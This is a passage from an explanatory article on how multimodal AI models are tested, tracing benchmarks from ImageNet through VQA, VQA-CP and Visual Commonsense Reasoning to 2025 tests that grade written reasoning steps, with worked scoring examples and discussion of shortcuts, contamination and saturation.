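# How multimodal AI is tested, from fixed benchmarks to open-ended cognitive examinations

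## What a multimodal test is, and the idea of a series of examinations

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in text and at least one other kind of input, such as images, video or sound. Large multimodal models of the 2020s, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families, accept a photograph and a typed question in the same request and reply in words. Some also produce pictures, sound or video. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 211 of them, with inputs ranging from still images to video, audio and three-dimensional scenes.

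New benchmarks have appeared quickly since about 2015, and their makers usually present each as harder or more revealing than the last. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) describe the benchmarks as a series of examinations that progresses from naming objects to planning, social judgement and creative work. They start with ImageNet, an image-naming contest that ran before multimodal models were common and showed how a high score can mislead.

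### From items to a score

An item is one question or task. A common format is an image, a question about the image and a few answers to choose from. The benchmark's makers hold an answer key with the right choice for every item. A program feeds the items to the model, compares the replies with the key and reports accuracy, the share of items the model got right.

Benchmark makers usually divide their data into splits. Developers train a model on the training split, adjust it using the validation split and report its accuracy on the test split, which should contain nothing from the other two. Some makers also withhold a private test set from the public so that nobody can train a model on it. Many benchmarks include a human baseline for comparison, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions.

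A test of this kind is static, because its items do not change or respond to what the model does. In an open-ended test, the model writes, makes or does something instead of choosing from a list of answers. *Large multimodal models evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares tests of understanding to a quiz and tests of generation to handing in a portfolio. Generated work is harder to mark. Human graders can mark it, as can an AI judge, a model that grades another model's answer. Either may use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Longer tasks also involve a harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, memory, prompts and number of steps, and the same model can score differently in two harnesses.

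Guessing complicates any comparison between formats. The chance level is the score that random guessing would get: 25% with four options, 50% with yes or no. If *a* is accuracy and *c* is the chance level, both written as fractions, the usual correction is

(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, so its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Setting this equal to *a* and solving for *k* gives the formula. A model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions scores (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60, while the same accuracy on yes/no questions gives 0.40. A score of zero means the model did no better than guessing, and a negative score means it did worse.

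The picture is crude, since knowledge is rarely all or nothing. A model that could rule out exactly two of four options on every question, and guessed between the other two, would average 50% and receive a corrected score of 0.33 without knowing any of the answers. The correction makes scores from different question formats roughly comparable, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers.

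### How a score can mislead

A test is saturated when leading models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. If five models all score between 97% and 98%, a few errors in the answer key could decide their order.

A model can also score well by using a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj repeat the standard example of a classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the green grass around them and fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. One way to look for shortcuts is a blind test, in which the model gets the question without the image or video. If the model answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana in a missing picture, and this matches the answer key, a correct answer to that item is not evidence that the model can interpret images.

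Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. For example, a developer may collect training data from a web page that contains an examination question from a textbook along with its solution. Both contamination and shortcuts weaken construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A test of chart reading has little construct validity if models do just as well without the charts.

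### ImageNet before multimodal models

In ImageNet, the system received a picture and returned labels. It had no text to read, so the test was not multimodal. It is still the best-documented early case of a benchmark that saturated while researchers were finding out what the scores meant.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest that began in 2010. The contest drew on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under concepts from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 photographs under 21,841 concepts, and the contest used 1,000 of these concepts. Teams received labelled photographs for training and unlabelled ones for the test, then sent their predictions to a server that held the hidden answers.

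The main measure was top-5 error. A system could offer five labels for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if none of the five matched the official one. This made some allowance for photographs that show several objects but have only one official label. Five random guesses among 1,000 categories would include the correct label 0.5% of the time, so chance hardly matters. The winning entries improved as follows, with figures up to 2013 from Russakovsky and colleagues and later ones from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

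| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. This type of model learns layers of image filters from examples, whereas earlier systems relied on features that people had designed. Trained only on the official data, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4%. A version trained with additional ImageNet pictures reached the often-quoted 15.3%. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2%, about ten points higher than either. A year later, the vast majority of entries used networks of the same type.

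*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, just below the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had measured for humans. The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's ability, because many of the human errors came from fine distinctions, in a list that included 120 breeds of dog, and from people not realising that a category was on the list. The paper also cautioned that its result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at object recognition in general. By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25% and the organisers retired the classification track.

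*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by texture. It used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface of another, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting clues, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People and four networks sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network of the period. ResNet-50's first choice for the elephant-skinned cat was "Indian elephant".

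In the same work, a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. When the team trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, its share of shape choices rose to 81%. The network could therefore use shape, but shape was often unnecessary for classifying ordinary ImageNet pictures.

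Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this reading. They point out that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so the texture filled more of the picture, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape. In their experiment, they weakened one kind of clue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% after they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% after a 6-by-6 shuffle, which also breaks up the small parts of an object. People kept 76% after the 6-by-6 shuffle, and two networks with more modern training kept 62% and 65%.

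"Small local shapes" may therefore describe what the older networks relied on better than "texture" does. For interpreting an ImageNet score, the disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, because in both experiments a standard network could classify many images correctly without the object's overall shape.

Image classifiers could also use backgrounds as a shortcut. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, removed the objects and trained networks on what remained. These networks classified the object-free pictures with roughly 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. An accuracy of 45% gives a chance-corrected score of about 0.38.

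That experiment shows that the backgrounds contain usable information, but ordinary classifiers depend on them less than its results might suggest. Networks trained on the full ImageNet scored only 12–21% when given backgrounds alone. Their accuracy fell by between 6 and 14 percentage points when an object's background came from a random class instead of its own. More accurate networks also tended to depend less on backgrounds, so some of the progress in the table above came from better object recognition.

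### The examination metaphor

Some researchers wanted to test vision systems by questioning them even before ImageNet had saturated. They were inspired by the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge puts written questions to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2014, Mateusz Malinowski and Mario Fritz's *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge* proposed testing machine understanding with everyday-language questions about real photographs. Donald Geman and colleagues described a stricter procedure in their 2015 paper *Visual Turing Test for Computer Vision Systems*. A program generates a sequence of yes/no questions about a street scene, and a human operator supplies the correct answers or rejects a question as ambiguous. The program picks questions whose answers it cannot predict from the answers already given, so a system that ignored the picture should get only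 about half of them right.

Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj extend the metaphor from a single test to the field's whole history, which they divide into four levels. Level I, foundational knowledge, covers roughly 2009 to 2015 and tests whether systems can recognize which objects are in a picture and where. ImageNet belongs here, as does COCO, a collection of cluttered everyday scenes in which systems must locate many objects at once. Level II, applied logic and comprehension, runs from about 2015 to 2020. Its tests consist of questions about images, some of which require several steps of reasoning or a choice among written justifications. Level III, expert-level multimodal integration, covers the broad examinations of the 2020s, including college-level problems with diagrams and questions about long videos. Level IV, abstract and creative intelligence, tests whether systems can plan and act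 in simulated homes, interpret social situations or think of new uses for a brick.

The paper orders the levels by difficulty and also claims that researchers built each one to expose the failures of the one before. Recognition systems had relied on texture, background and other regularities of their datasets, so researchers turned to questions that require reasoning about the picture. Models then learned to answer many of those questions from patterns in language, such as the usual colour of a banana, so researchers moved to expert material that should be harder to guess. Contamination became the chief worry at Level III because training data came from the open web. The simulated environments of Level IV partly address this, because a simulator can generate a new setting for every run.

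Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj apply Goodhart's law to this history, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Developers optimise for a fixed test until scores saturate, and researchers then design a new examination to refute the impression of intelligence that the high scores have created. They add that as tests probe deeper skills, they cost more to run and the marking often becomes less reliable, because it relies on judgement instead of an answer key.

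## Visual question answering (2015–2018)

The visual Turing test that Geman and colleagues described needed a human operator to supply the answers. In the same year, *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced a benchmark of questions about pictures whose answers a program could mark. VQA stands for visual question answering, in which a system receives a picture and a question in ordinary English and returns a short answer.

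The dataset contains 204,721 photographs of cluttered everyday scenes from the COCO collection. It also has 50,000 clip-art scenes for researchers who wanted to study reasoning without having to recognise objects in photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions. Their instructions described a smart robot that could already name objects, colours, places and facial expressions, and asked them to stump it with a question that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer. The team also tried a toddler and an alien in pilot runs, but the robot drew the most varied questions. Three workers each wrote one question per picture, which gave 614,163 questions about the photographs, from "How many slices of pizza are there?" to "Does this person have 20/20 vision?"

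### Marking by agreement

Ten other workers answered each question in a word or a short phrase. People often choose different words for the same thing, so the score of an answer depends on how many of the ten gave it:

score = min(*n* / 3, 1)

Here *n* is the number of people who gave exactly that answer, after a program has converted the answers to lowercase, removed punctuation and articles, and turned number words into digits.

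Suppose the question is "What colour is the sofa?" and six people answered "white", two "off-white" and two "tan". A model that answers "white" scores 1, "off-white" scores 2/3, and "beige" scores 0. The official program refines this by leaving out each of the ten people in turn, scoring the answer against the other nine, and averaging the ten results. For "off-white", two of the ten rounds leave out someone who gave that answer and score 1/3, while the other eight score 2/3, so the final score is (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.60. An answer given by three people scores 0.90, and one given by four or more scores 1.

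This rule also lowers the human baseline, which was 83.30% on the photographs. If each person in the sofa example is scored against the other nine, the six who said "white" get 1 and the other four get 1/3, an average of 0.73, although nobody misread the picture. A model that has learned to give the usual word, "white", gets full marks. On a sample of 3,000 questions, people scored 80.62% when they wrote their own answers and 88.53% when they chose from a list of 18, so wording and ambiguity probably account for much of their apparent error.

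### Answering without the picture

Agrawal and colleagues also trained models that received only the question, an early form of the blind test. The table compares model and human scores on the photographs, in per cent. The question-only model is a network that processes the question word by word. The model below it in the table adds image features from a network trained on ImageNet.

| Who answered | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
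|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Commonest answer for the question's opening words | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Model, question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Model, question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| People, question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

Access to the picture raised the model's score by only seven points, but raised people's by more than 40. Without the picture, the model scored almost ten points higher than people did. The comparison is rough because the people answered a different sample of questions. A plausible reason for the gap is that people could rely only on common sense, while the model had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source and could learn which answers usually went with which words.

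Many answers could be guessed from the question alone. About 38% of the questions had yes/no answers, and 59% of those answers were "yes". Always answering "yes" scored 71% on these questions, partly because the scoring rule gives full marks to a "yes" even if only four of ten people chose it. Colours were often guessable too, since most bananas, for example, are yellow. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported more such patterns. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%.

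The last pattern arose because the workers looked at the photograph while writing their questions, so they tended to ask whether there was a clock tower only when there was one. The instructions told them to write questions that required the image, and many individual questions do require it. But a model could still guess well from the statistics of the whole collection.

Models did use the picture for some types of question. With a simpler model that treats the question as an unordered set of words, adding the image raised accuracy on "what sport" questions from 38% to 81%, and on "what animal" questions from 23% to 60%. It lowered accuracy slightly on "how many" questions, from 44% to 40%, and made no difference on "is there" questions. The image features helped when the overall scene revealed the answer, but did little for counting or for checking whether something was present.

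MCB, a model from UC Berkeley and Sony, won the first VQA challenge in 2016. It scored 66.47%, according to *Open-Ended Visual Question-Answering* (2016), and became a standard point of comparison for the repairs that followed.

### VQA v2: two pictures for each question

Goyal and colleagues set out to give each question a second picture with a different answer. A worker saw the question, its answer and 24 photographs that resembled the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. Ten new workers then answered the question about the new picture. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million picture-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the first VQA dataset.

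The question "What colour is the fire hydrant?" might be paired with two photographs, one showing a red hydrant and the other a yellow one. A blind model receives only the question, so it gives the same answer both times and can get at most one right, however well it has learned that hydrants are usually red.

To have this effect, the answers have to be balanced for each question separately. If only the total numbers of "yes" and "no" answers across the dataset were equal, a blind model could still learn that "Is there a clock" goes with "yes" (98% of the time in the original data) and "Is the man standing" with "no" (69%).

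The pairing was incomplete. The workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, for instance because none of the 24 options showed a banana that wasn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. Blind models therefore kept some of their advantage, beyond the half marks they could get on a perfect pair.

Models trained on the original data still scored lower on the new validation questions than on the old ones. The question-only model dropped from 48.21% to 41.40%, MCB dropped from 60.36% to 54.22%, and two other models with access to the image lost 6.8 points each. The models with access to the image lost about as much as the question-only model, which suggests that they had relied on the same language patterns, though the new images were also hard to tell apart from the originals. Training on the full new dataset raised MCB to 59.14%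 but the question-only model to only 43.01%, so the gap between them widened from 12.8 points to 16.1.

The pairs also allow a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which a model gets both answers right. One model from the same study, HieCoAtt, averaged 54.57% on single questions after training on the new data but got both answers right in 17.7% of the pairs. It gave the same answer to both pictures in about half the pairs.

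### VQA-CP: different answers in training and test

VQA v2 weakened the language patterns, but those that remained were the same in the training and test data, so models could still score better by learning them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the data so that models relying on these patterns would score worse. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", where a prior is the answer one would expect from the question alone.

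They sorted the questions into groups by opening words and answer. For example, questions that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white" form one group, and those with the answer "black" form another. They then put each whole group into either the training split or the test split, choosing groups so that about 99% of the words in the test questions, and about 96% of the test answers, also occurred in training. A model could therefore learn what red looks like from other kinds of question. In the version built from VQA v2, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test.

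Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj illustrate the split with an example in which 80% of bananas are yellow in training and 20% are yellow in the test. The actual rule was stricter, because each pairing of a question's opening words with an answer appears in either the training set or the test set, but not both. A system that always gives the most common training answer for a question's opening words would score zero if the people who supplied the reference answers always agreed.

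The table shows the same designs' percentage scores when trained and tested on the ordinary VQA v2 splits and on the rearranged ones.

| System | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for the opening words | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Question and image, baseline | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

MCB's score fell by 23 points and the baseline's by 32. On yes/no questions MCB scored 41%, worse than chance, presumably because it kept giving the answers that had been correct in training.

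The size of this fall is partly due to the test's design, which penalises guessing the usual answer, even though that would be sensible elsewhere. Someone who can't make out the colour of a banana would reasonably guess yellow. Agrawal and colleagues accept this, and suggest that future systems could fall back on priors when the visual evidence is weak. Their own model, GVQA, separated recognising what was in the picture from working out what kind of answer the question required. It scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, six points more than SAN, the model it was based on, but almost four points less than SAN on the ordinary VQA v2.

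### Beating VQA-CP without better vision

VQA-CP prompted a series of methods meant to make models rely more on the image. Two of them, HINT and SCR, used human hints about which regions mattered for each answer and trained the model to be more sensitive to those regions. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, reran both with deliberately bad hints. The model scored 40.1% on VQA-CP v2 before either method was applied. HINT raised the score to 48.2% with human hints, 48.0% with hints that pointed to irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random hints. SCR raised it by about nine points with each type of hint.

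The team concluded that the extra training made the models forget the priors, regardless of which part of the image it directed them to. To check this, they applied a crude penalty to just 1% of the training data, pushing the model to score every possible answer as zero. The model reached 48.9% accuracy. Reich and Schultz (2024) defend the general approach in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, arguing that the image features in these experiments often did not contain the relevant object and that the methods work much better once that is corrected.

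Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found a more basic problem. The way VQA-CP was built makes answers that are common in training for a given question opening rare in the test, and vice versa. They wrote a program that counts the training answers for each opening and then guesses at random with the odds reversed. It ignores the picture and everything in the question after the opening words. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, above every published method in their comparison, but almost nothing on all other questions.

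Most published methods exploited the reversal less openly. Some used the question's opening words directly. Many developers also tuned their models on the test questions because VQA-CP came without a validation split, and this favoured whatever settings happened to reverse the priors. Developers usually checked that a model still worked on ordinary data by retraining it on VQA v2, but this check failed to expose the problem because the answers in VQA v2 are more evenly distributed, which leaves less to reverse.

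Teney and colleagues showed how misleading the overall score could be with a method of their own, which penalised a model for giving the right answer when the question came with a random picture. The method raised the overall score on VQA-CP from 38.82% to 55.37%, but on the harder questions, those that were neither yes/no nor number, the score rose only from 43.95% to 44.20%. The same model lost ten points on held-out questions that followed the training distribution. A lighter penalty raised the score on the harder questions by two points and lost about half as much on the held-out ones. They recommended judging methods on the harder questions alone and testing the same trained model both on data that follows the training distribution and on data that doesn't.

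### After 2018

Entries from 2019 on the public VQA v2 leaderboard scored between 74% and 76%, compared with 80.83% for people. Researchers were already building tests that required models to give reasons, so the field started to move on before VQA v2 was saturated. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu et al., November 2021) reported 81.26% for a system from Alibaba, which combined the votes of 46 models with separate modules for reading text and clocks.

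The system trailed people by two points on yes/no questions and nine points on number questions. It came out ahead overall only because it scored 72.67% to their 67.97% on the remaining questions, where people lose the most marks for unusual wording. Its visual models were trained on the crowd's own answers and chose from a fixed list of 3,129, which helped them predict the crowd's most common answer.

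Researchers still report results on VQA v2, though it is no longer obligatory. *FlashVLM* (2025), which proposes a way to cut the image data a model processes, includes it among its benchmarks, and *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses it as test data. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports results on 16 visual benchmarks, but not on VQA v2.

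*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) pooled many benchmarks and selected items that most current models still fail. A third of these items came from VQA v2. Some may be visually difficult, but models could also fail because the marking rule requires the exact word that crowd workers gave.

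## Visual Commonsense Reasoning and tests that ask for reasons (2019–2025)

Most answers in VQA were only a word or two long, so it was hard to tell a lucky guess from real understanding of the scene. *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a test in which a model must also justify its answer. The team presented it at a conference in 2019.

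VCR has about 290,000 questions on 110,000 film stills. Software numbered the people and objects in each still, so a question can refer to "person 1" instead of "the woman on the right". Crowd workers wrote each question, its answer and a rationale of a sentence or so explaining why the answer is right. About 38% of the questions ask why or how something is happening.

One still shows an armed robbery, and the question is why person 1 is pointing a gun at person 2. The model has to choose from four answers, and the right one is that persons 1 and 3 are robbing the bank and person 2 is its manager. The model then has to choose from four rationales, and the right one is that person 3 is waiting by a vault for someone to open it. The other three rationales also mention banks or robbers, so the topic alone doesn't identify the right one.

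The test gives separate scores for answers and rationales, and a joint score that gives credit only if both choices are right. When choosing a rationale, the model always receives the question and the correct answer, even if it chose a wrong one earlier. Random guessing gets each choice right 25% of the time and both right 6.25% of the time.

### Adversarial matching

People who write wrong options by hand tend to leave clues in the wording. Zellers and colleagues gave a text model only the answer options from four earlier video datasets, without the questions or videos. It picked the right option 34–46% of the time, when chance was 20%. To avoid this problem, they built VCR's wrong options from right answers to other questions, using a procedure they called adversarial matching:

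1. A program collects the right answers to other questions and renumbers the people in them to match the people in the current still.
2. BERT, a language model, estimates how likely each borrowed answer is to be a reply to the current question (*P*fit).
3. A second model estimates the probability that the borrowed answer means the same as the true one (*P*same).
4. The program combines the two into a weight, ln *P*fit + *λ* ln(1 − *P*same), where *λ* sets how heavily similarity counts against an option.
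5. An algorithm pairs every question with one borrowed answer, using each answer once, so that the total weight is as high as possible.
6. Two more rounds supply the other wrong options, now also penalising similarity to options already chosen.

Suppose the question is why person 1 is running, the true answer is that she is late for her train, and *λ* is 0.1. Three candidates might compare as follows, using made-up probabilities.

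| Borrowed answer | *P*fit | *P*same | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is about to miss her train | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.57 |
| She is chasing her dog | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.52 |
| The soup is too hot | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 |

The dog is narrowly the best wrong answer. The first option fits the question better but would also be correct, and the soup would be too easy to rule out. A higher *λ* makes the test easier for both people and machines. The team tried several values on crowd workers and chose 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales. People scored roughly 90% at those settings.

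Each answer appears once as the right option and three times as a wrong one, so the answer alone doesn't indicate whether it is right. As intended, BERT scored close to chance when given only the options.

### What models scored

The table gives the original test results in per cent. MLB was the best of the models the team adapted from VQA, and R2C was the team's own model, which combines BERT text features with image features.

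| Who answered | Answer | Rationale | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| BERT, options only | 27.7 | 26.2 | 7.3 |
| BERT, question and options, no image | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 |
| MLB | 46.2 | 36.8 | 17.2 |
| R2C | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
| People | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

The answer scores in the paper's abstract, over 90% for people and about 65% for R2C, are easy to confuse with the joint scores, which are 85% and 44%. The human scores come from majority votes of five workers on 200 questions. With so few questions, the human joint score is uncertain by about five points either way.

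BERT did well without the picture, especially on rationales. When the team removed R2C's image features, its validation score fell 10.7 points on answers but only 4.0 on rationales. The part of the test meant to check the model's reasons therefore depended less on the image. In May 2019, a text-only entry on the official leaderboard, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, chose the right rationale 69.1% of the time, more often than R2C did with the picture.

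The best joint score on the leaderboard reached 66.8% in September 2019 and 72.0% in June 2021. *GPT4RoI* (2023), which connects a large language model to selected regions of an image, raised it to 81.6%. In July 2024 an anonymous entry called OV-Grounding scored 91.4% on answers, 92.8% on rationales and 85.0% on both together, equal to the human joint score.

If both choices depended on understanding the scene, a model that answered a question correctly should also be more likely to pick the right rationale. The scores show almost no such link. R2C's joint score was 44.0%, and it would have been 43.8% (0.651 × 0.673) if its two choices were unrelated. For BERT without the image, the figures were 35.0% and 34.8%. This is probably partly because the team trained a separate model for each choice and supplied the right answer before the rationale was chosen.

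### Shortcuts in the options

Adversarial matching removed most of the clues in the options, but some remained in how the options related to the question. People often repeat a question's key words when they answer in full sentences. *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Ye and Kovashka, 2021) gives the example of a question about what person 1 thinks of person 2's dress. The right option mentions both people and the dress, while one wrong option is "She does not approve."

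They found that the correct option shared the most person numbers with the question in 67.8% of answer items and 65.2% of rationale items. To test whether models relied on this overlap, they replaced the numbers in correct options with pronouns and put the question's numbers into the wrong options. On questions about a single person, four models' scores fell by an average of about five points on answers and six on rationales. R2C's answer score fell from 64.5% to 58.5%, still far above chance, so this shortcut explains only part of its performance. The unfamiliar wording may also have caused some of the drop.

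The rationales had a similar weakness, because they often repeat words from the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, gave models the picture, the right answer and the four rationales, but not the question. R2C's rationale score fell only from 67.2% to 66.3%. This is weaker evidence of a flaw than it seems, since an answer often implies the question. For example, "They are robbing the bank" is enough to look for a matching rationale without seeing the question.

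Li, Guo and colleagues also replaced words with synonyms throughout the test, and R2C's rationale score fell to 54.7%. Their paraphrasing tool was crude, turning "He's about to start singing" into "He's around to begin singing", so some of the drop may reflect bad English. *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2024) likewise reports that models relied on links between pieces of text, especially when choosing rationales.

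### Grading written steps

In VCR, models never had to write their own reasons. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj argue that evaluation should move from final answers to the reasoning process. Several tests from 2025 attempt this by grading a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out when answering.

*VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to video. Here VCR stands for Video Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, and the test is unrelated to the film-still test. It has 1,034 questions on 859 videos, and about half of the questions are multiple-choice. Gemini 2.0 drafted reference steps for each question, and people checked them. Of the 4,078 steps, 68% involve perception, such as noticing who appears when, and the rest involve reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from what the video shows.

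GPT-4o, acting as an AI judge, splits a model's explanation into steps and compares them with the reference:

recall = reference steps found in the explanation / all reference steps

precision = correct steps / (correct steps + incorrect steps)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. One video has two news anchors, a man at the start and a woman about two minutes in, and the question is how many anchors appear. The three reference steps are to identify the man, dismiss the reporters and interviewees who follow, and identify the woman. Qwen2.5-VL-72B identified the man, mistook someone in a warehouse for a second anchor, and wrote that there were no others. Its final answer, two, was right. By my reading of the scoring rules, one of the model's three steps is correct and the model covers one of the three reference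 steps, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3.

OpenAI's o1 did best, with an F1 of 62.8 and 56.7% accuracy on final answers. Without the video, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 51.7% to 13.8% and GPT-4o's from 46.9% to 9.8%, which suggests that the questions require it.

Across models, F1 averaged 33.5 on perception steps and 42.5 on reasoning steps, so Qi and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. Short explanations may account for much of that gap. InternVideo2.5-8B wrote very little about the video, but nearly all of it was right (98.4% precision and 6.9% recall on perception steps). It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-VL-7B (33.0% to 30.4%) but had a lower overall F1 (21.2 to 38.2). The five closed models wrote fuller explanations, and two of them scored higher on perception than on reasoning.

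The precision formula also ignores steps that the judge considers irrelevant, so a model can pad its explanation with them at no cost.

*GeoChain* (Yerramilli, Pande and colleagues, 2025) fixes the steps in advance by having a model answer the same 21 questions about each street-level photograph, from broad ones such as the hemisphere to the city and coordinates. The full collection has 1.46 million images, of which the team used 2,088 to compare models. The main measure, the pass score, is the average share of the 21 questions that a model gets right. Coordinates count as right if they are within 50 km.

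| Model | Pass score (%) | Within 25 km (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.84 | 59.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.77 | 55.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.25 | 57.84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.23 | 40.34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.42 | 48.61 |

A model that got the first 17 questions right and the last four wrong would score 17/21, or 81%, without locating the photograph. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher pass score than GPT-4.1 mini but placed fewer photographs within 25 km of their true location. The score also doesn't measure whether the later answers follow from the earlier ones. A model that recognised the city at once could work backwards to the country, continent and hemisphere.

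For questions such as whether a boat is visible, the answer key relies on another vision model's labels, so a model with better vision could lose marks for a correct answer. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) used only 13 of the 21 questions, choosing those with high-quality annotations.

### Whether the steps led to the answer

Grading the steps can expose a lucky answer, as with the news anchors, but even good steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Qi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between models' F1 scores and their accuracy, but this could simply mean stronger models are better at both answering and explaining.

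They also had some models answer without writing any steps. GPT-4o's accuracy was 46.3% without steps and 46.9% with them, so writing steps made almost no difference overall, though it may have helped on some questions and hurt on others. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained seven points from writing steps, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost almost five.

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations with those of three expert players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where street photographs were taken. The experts, one of them the reigning world champion, wrote 800 explanations for 500 locations. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 91.2% of the time, within the experts' range of 90.0% to 97.3%. Its explanations had an F1 of 43.4 when compared with the experts', while the experts' explanations averaged 56.7 when compared with one another. Experts cite different clues for the same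 place, so a low score doesn't always mean a model's reasons are wrong.

In the low-scoring explanations, models often named the location first and then listed evidence, so the evidence cannot have helped to produce the guess. The team also gave a language model the city and country without the photograph and had it invent the evidence. These explanations scored 18.1, not far below those from two models that were given the photograph, Qwen3-VL-8B (22.4) and Llama-3.2-11B (24.0).

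## Winoground and tests of word order (2017–2025)

The shortcuts in VQA and VCR came largely from patterns in how people word questions and answers. Other researchers controlled the wording much more tightly to test compositional understanding, the ability to work out a sentence's meaning from its words and how they fit together. Swapping the colours in "a girl in white facing a man in black" produces a caption with the same words that describes a different scene. A model that ignores word order, treating a caption as a "bag of words", can't tell which of the two scenes a photograph shows.

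### Questions generated from a scene description

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) used a computer to generate both the pictures and the questions in *CLEVR*, a benchmark they presented at a conference in 2017. For each picture, a program places three to ten objects at random and draws them. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The program therefore has a complete record of every object's properties and position, called a scene graph.

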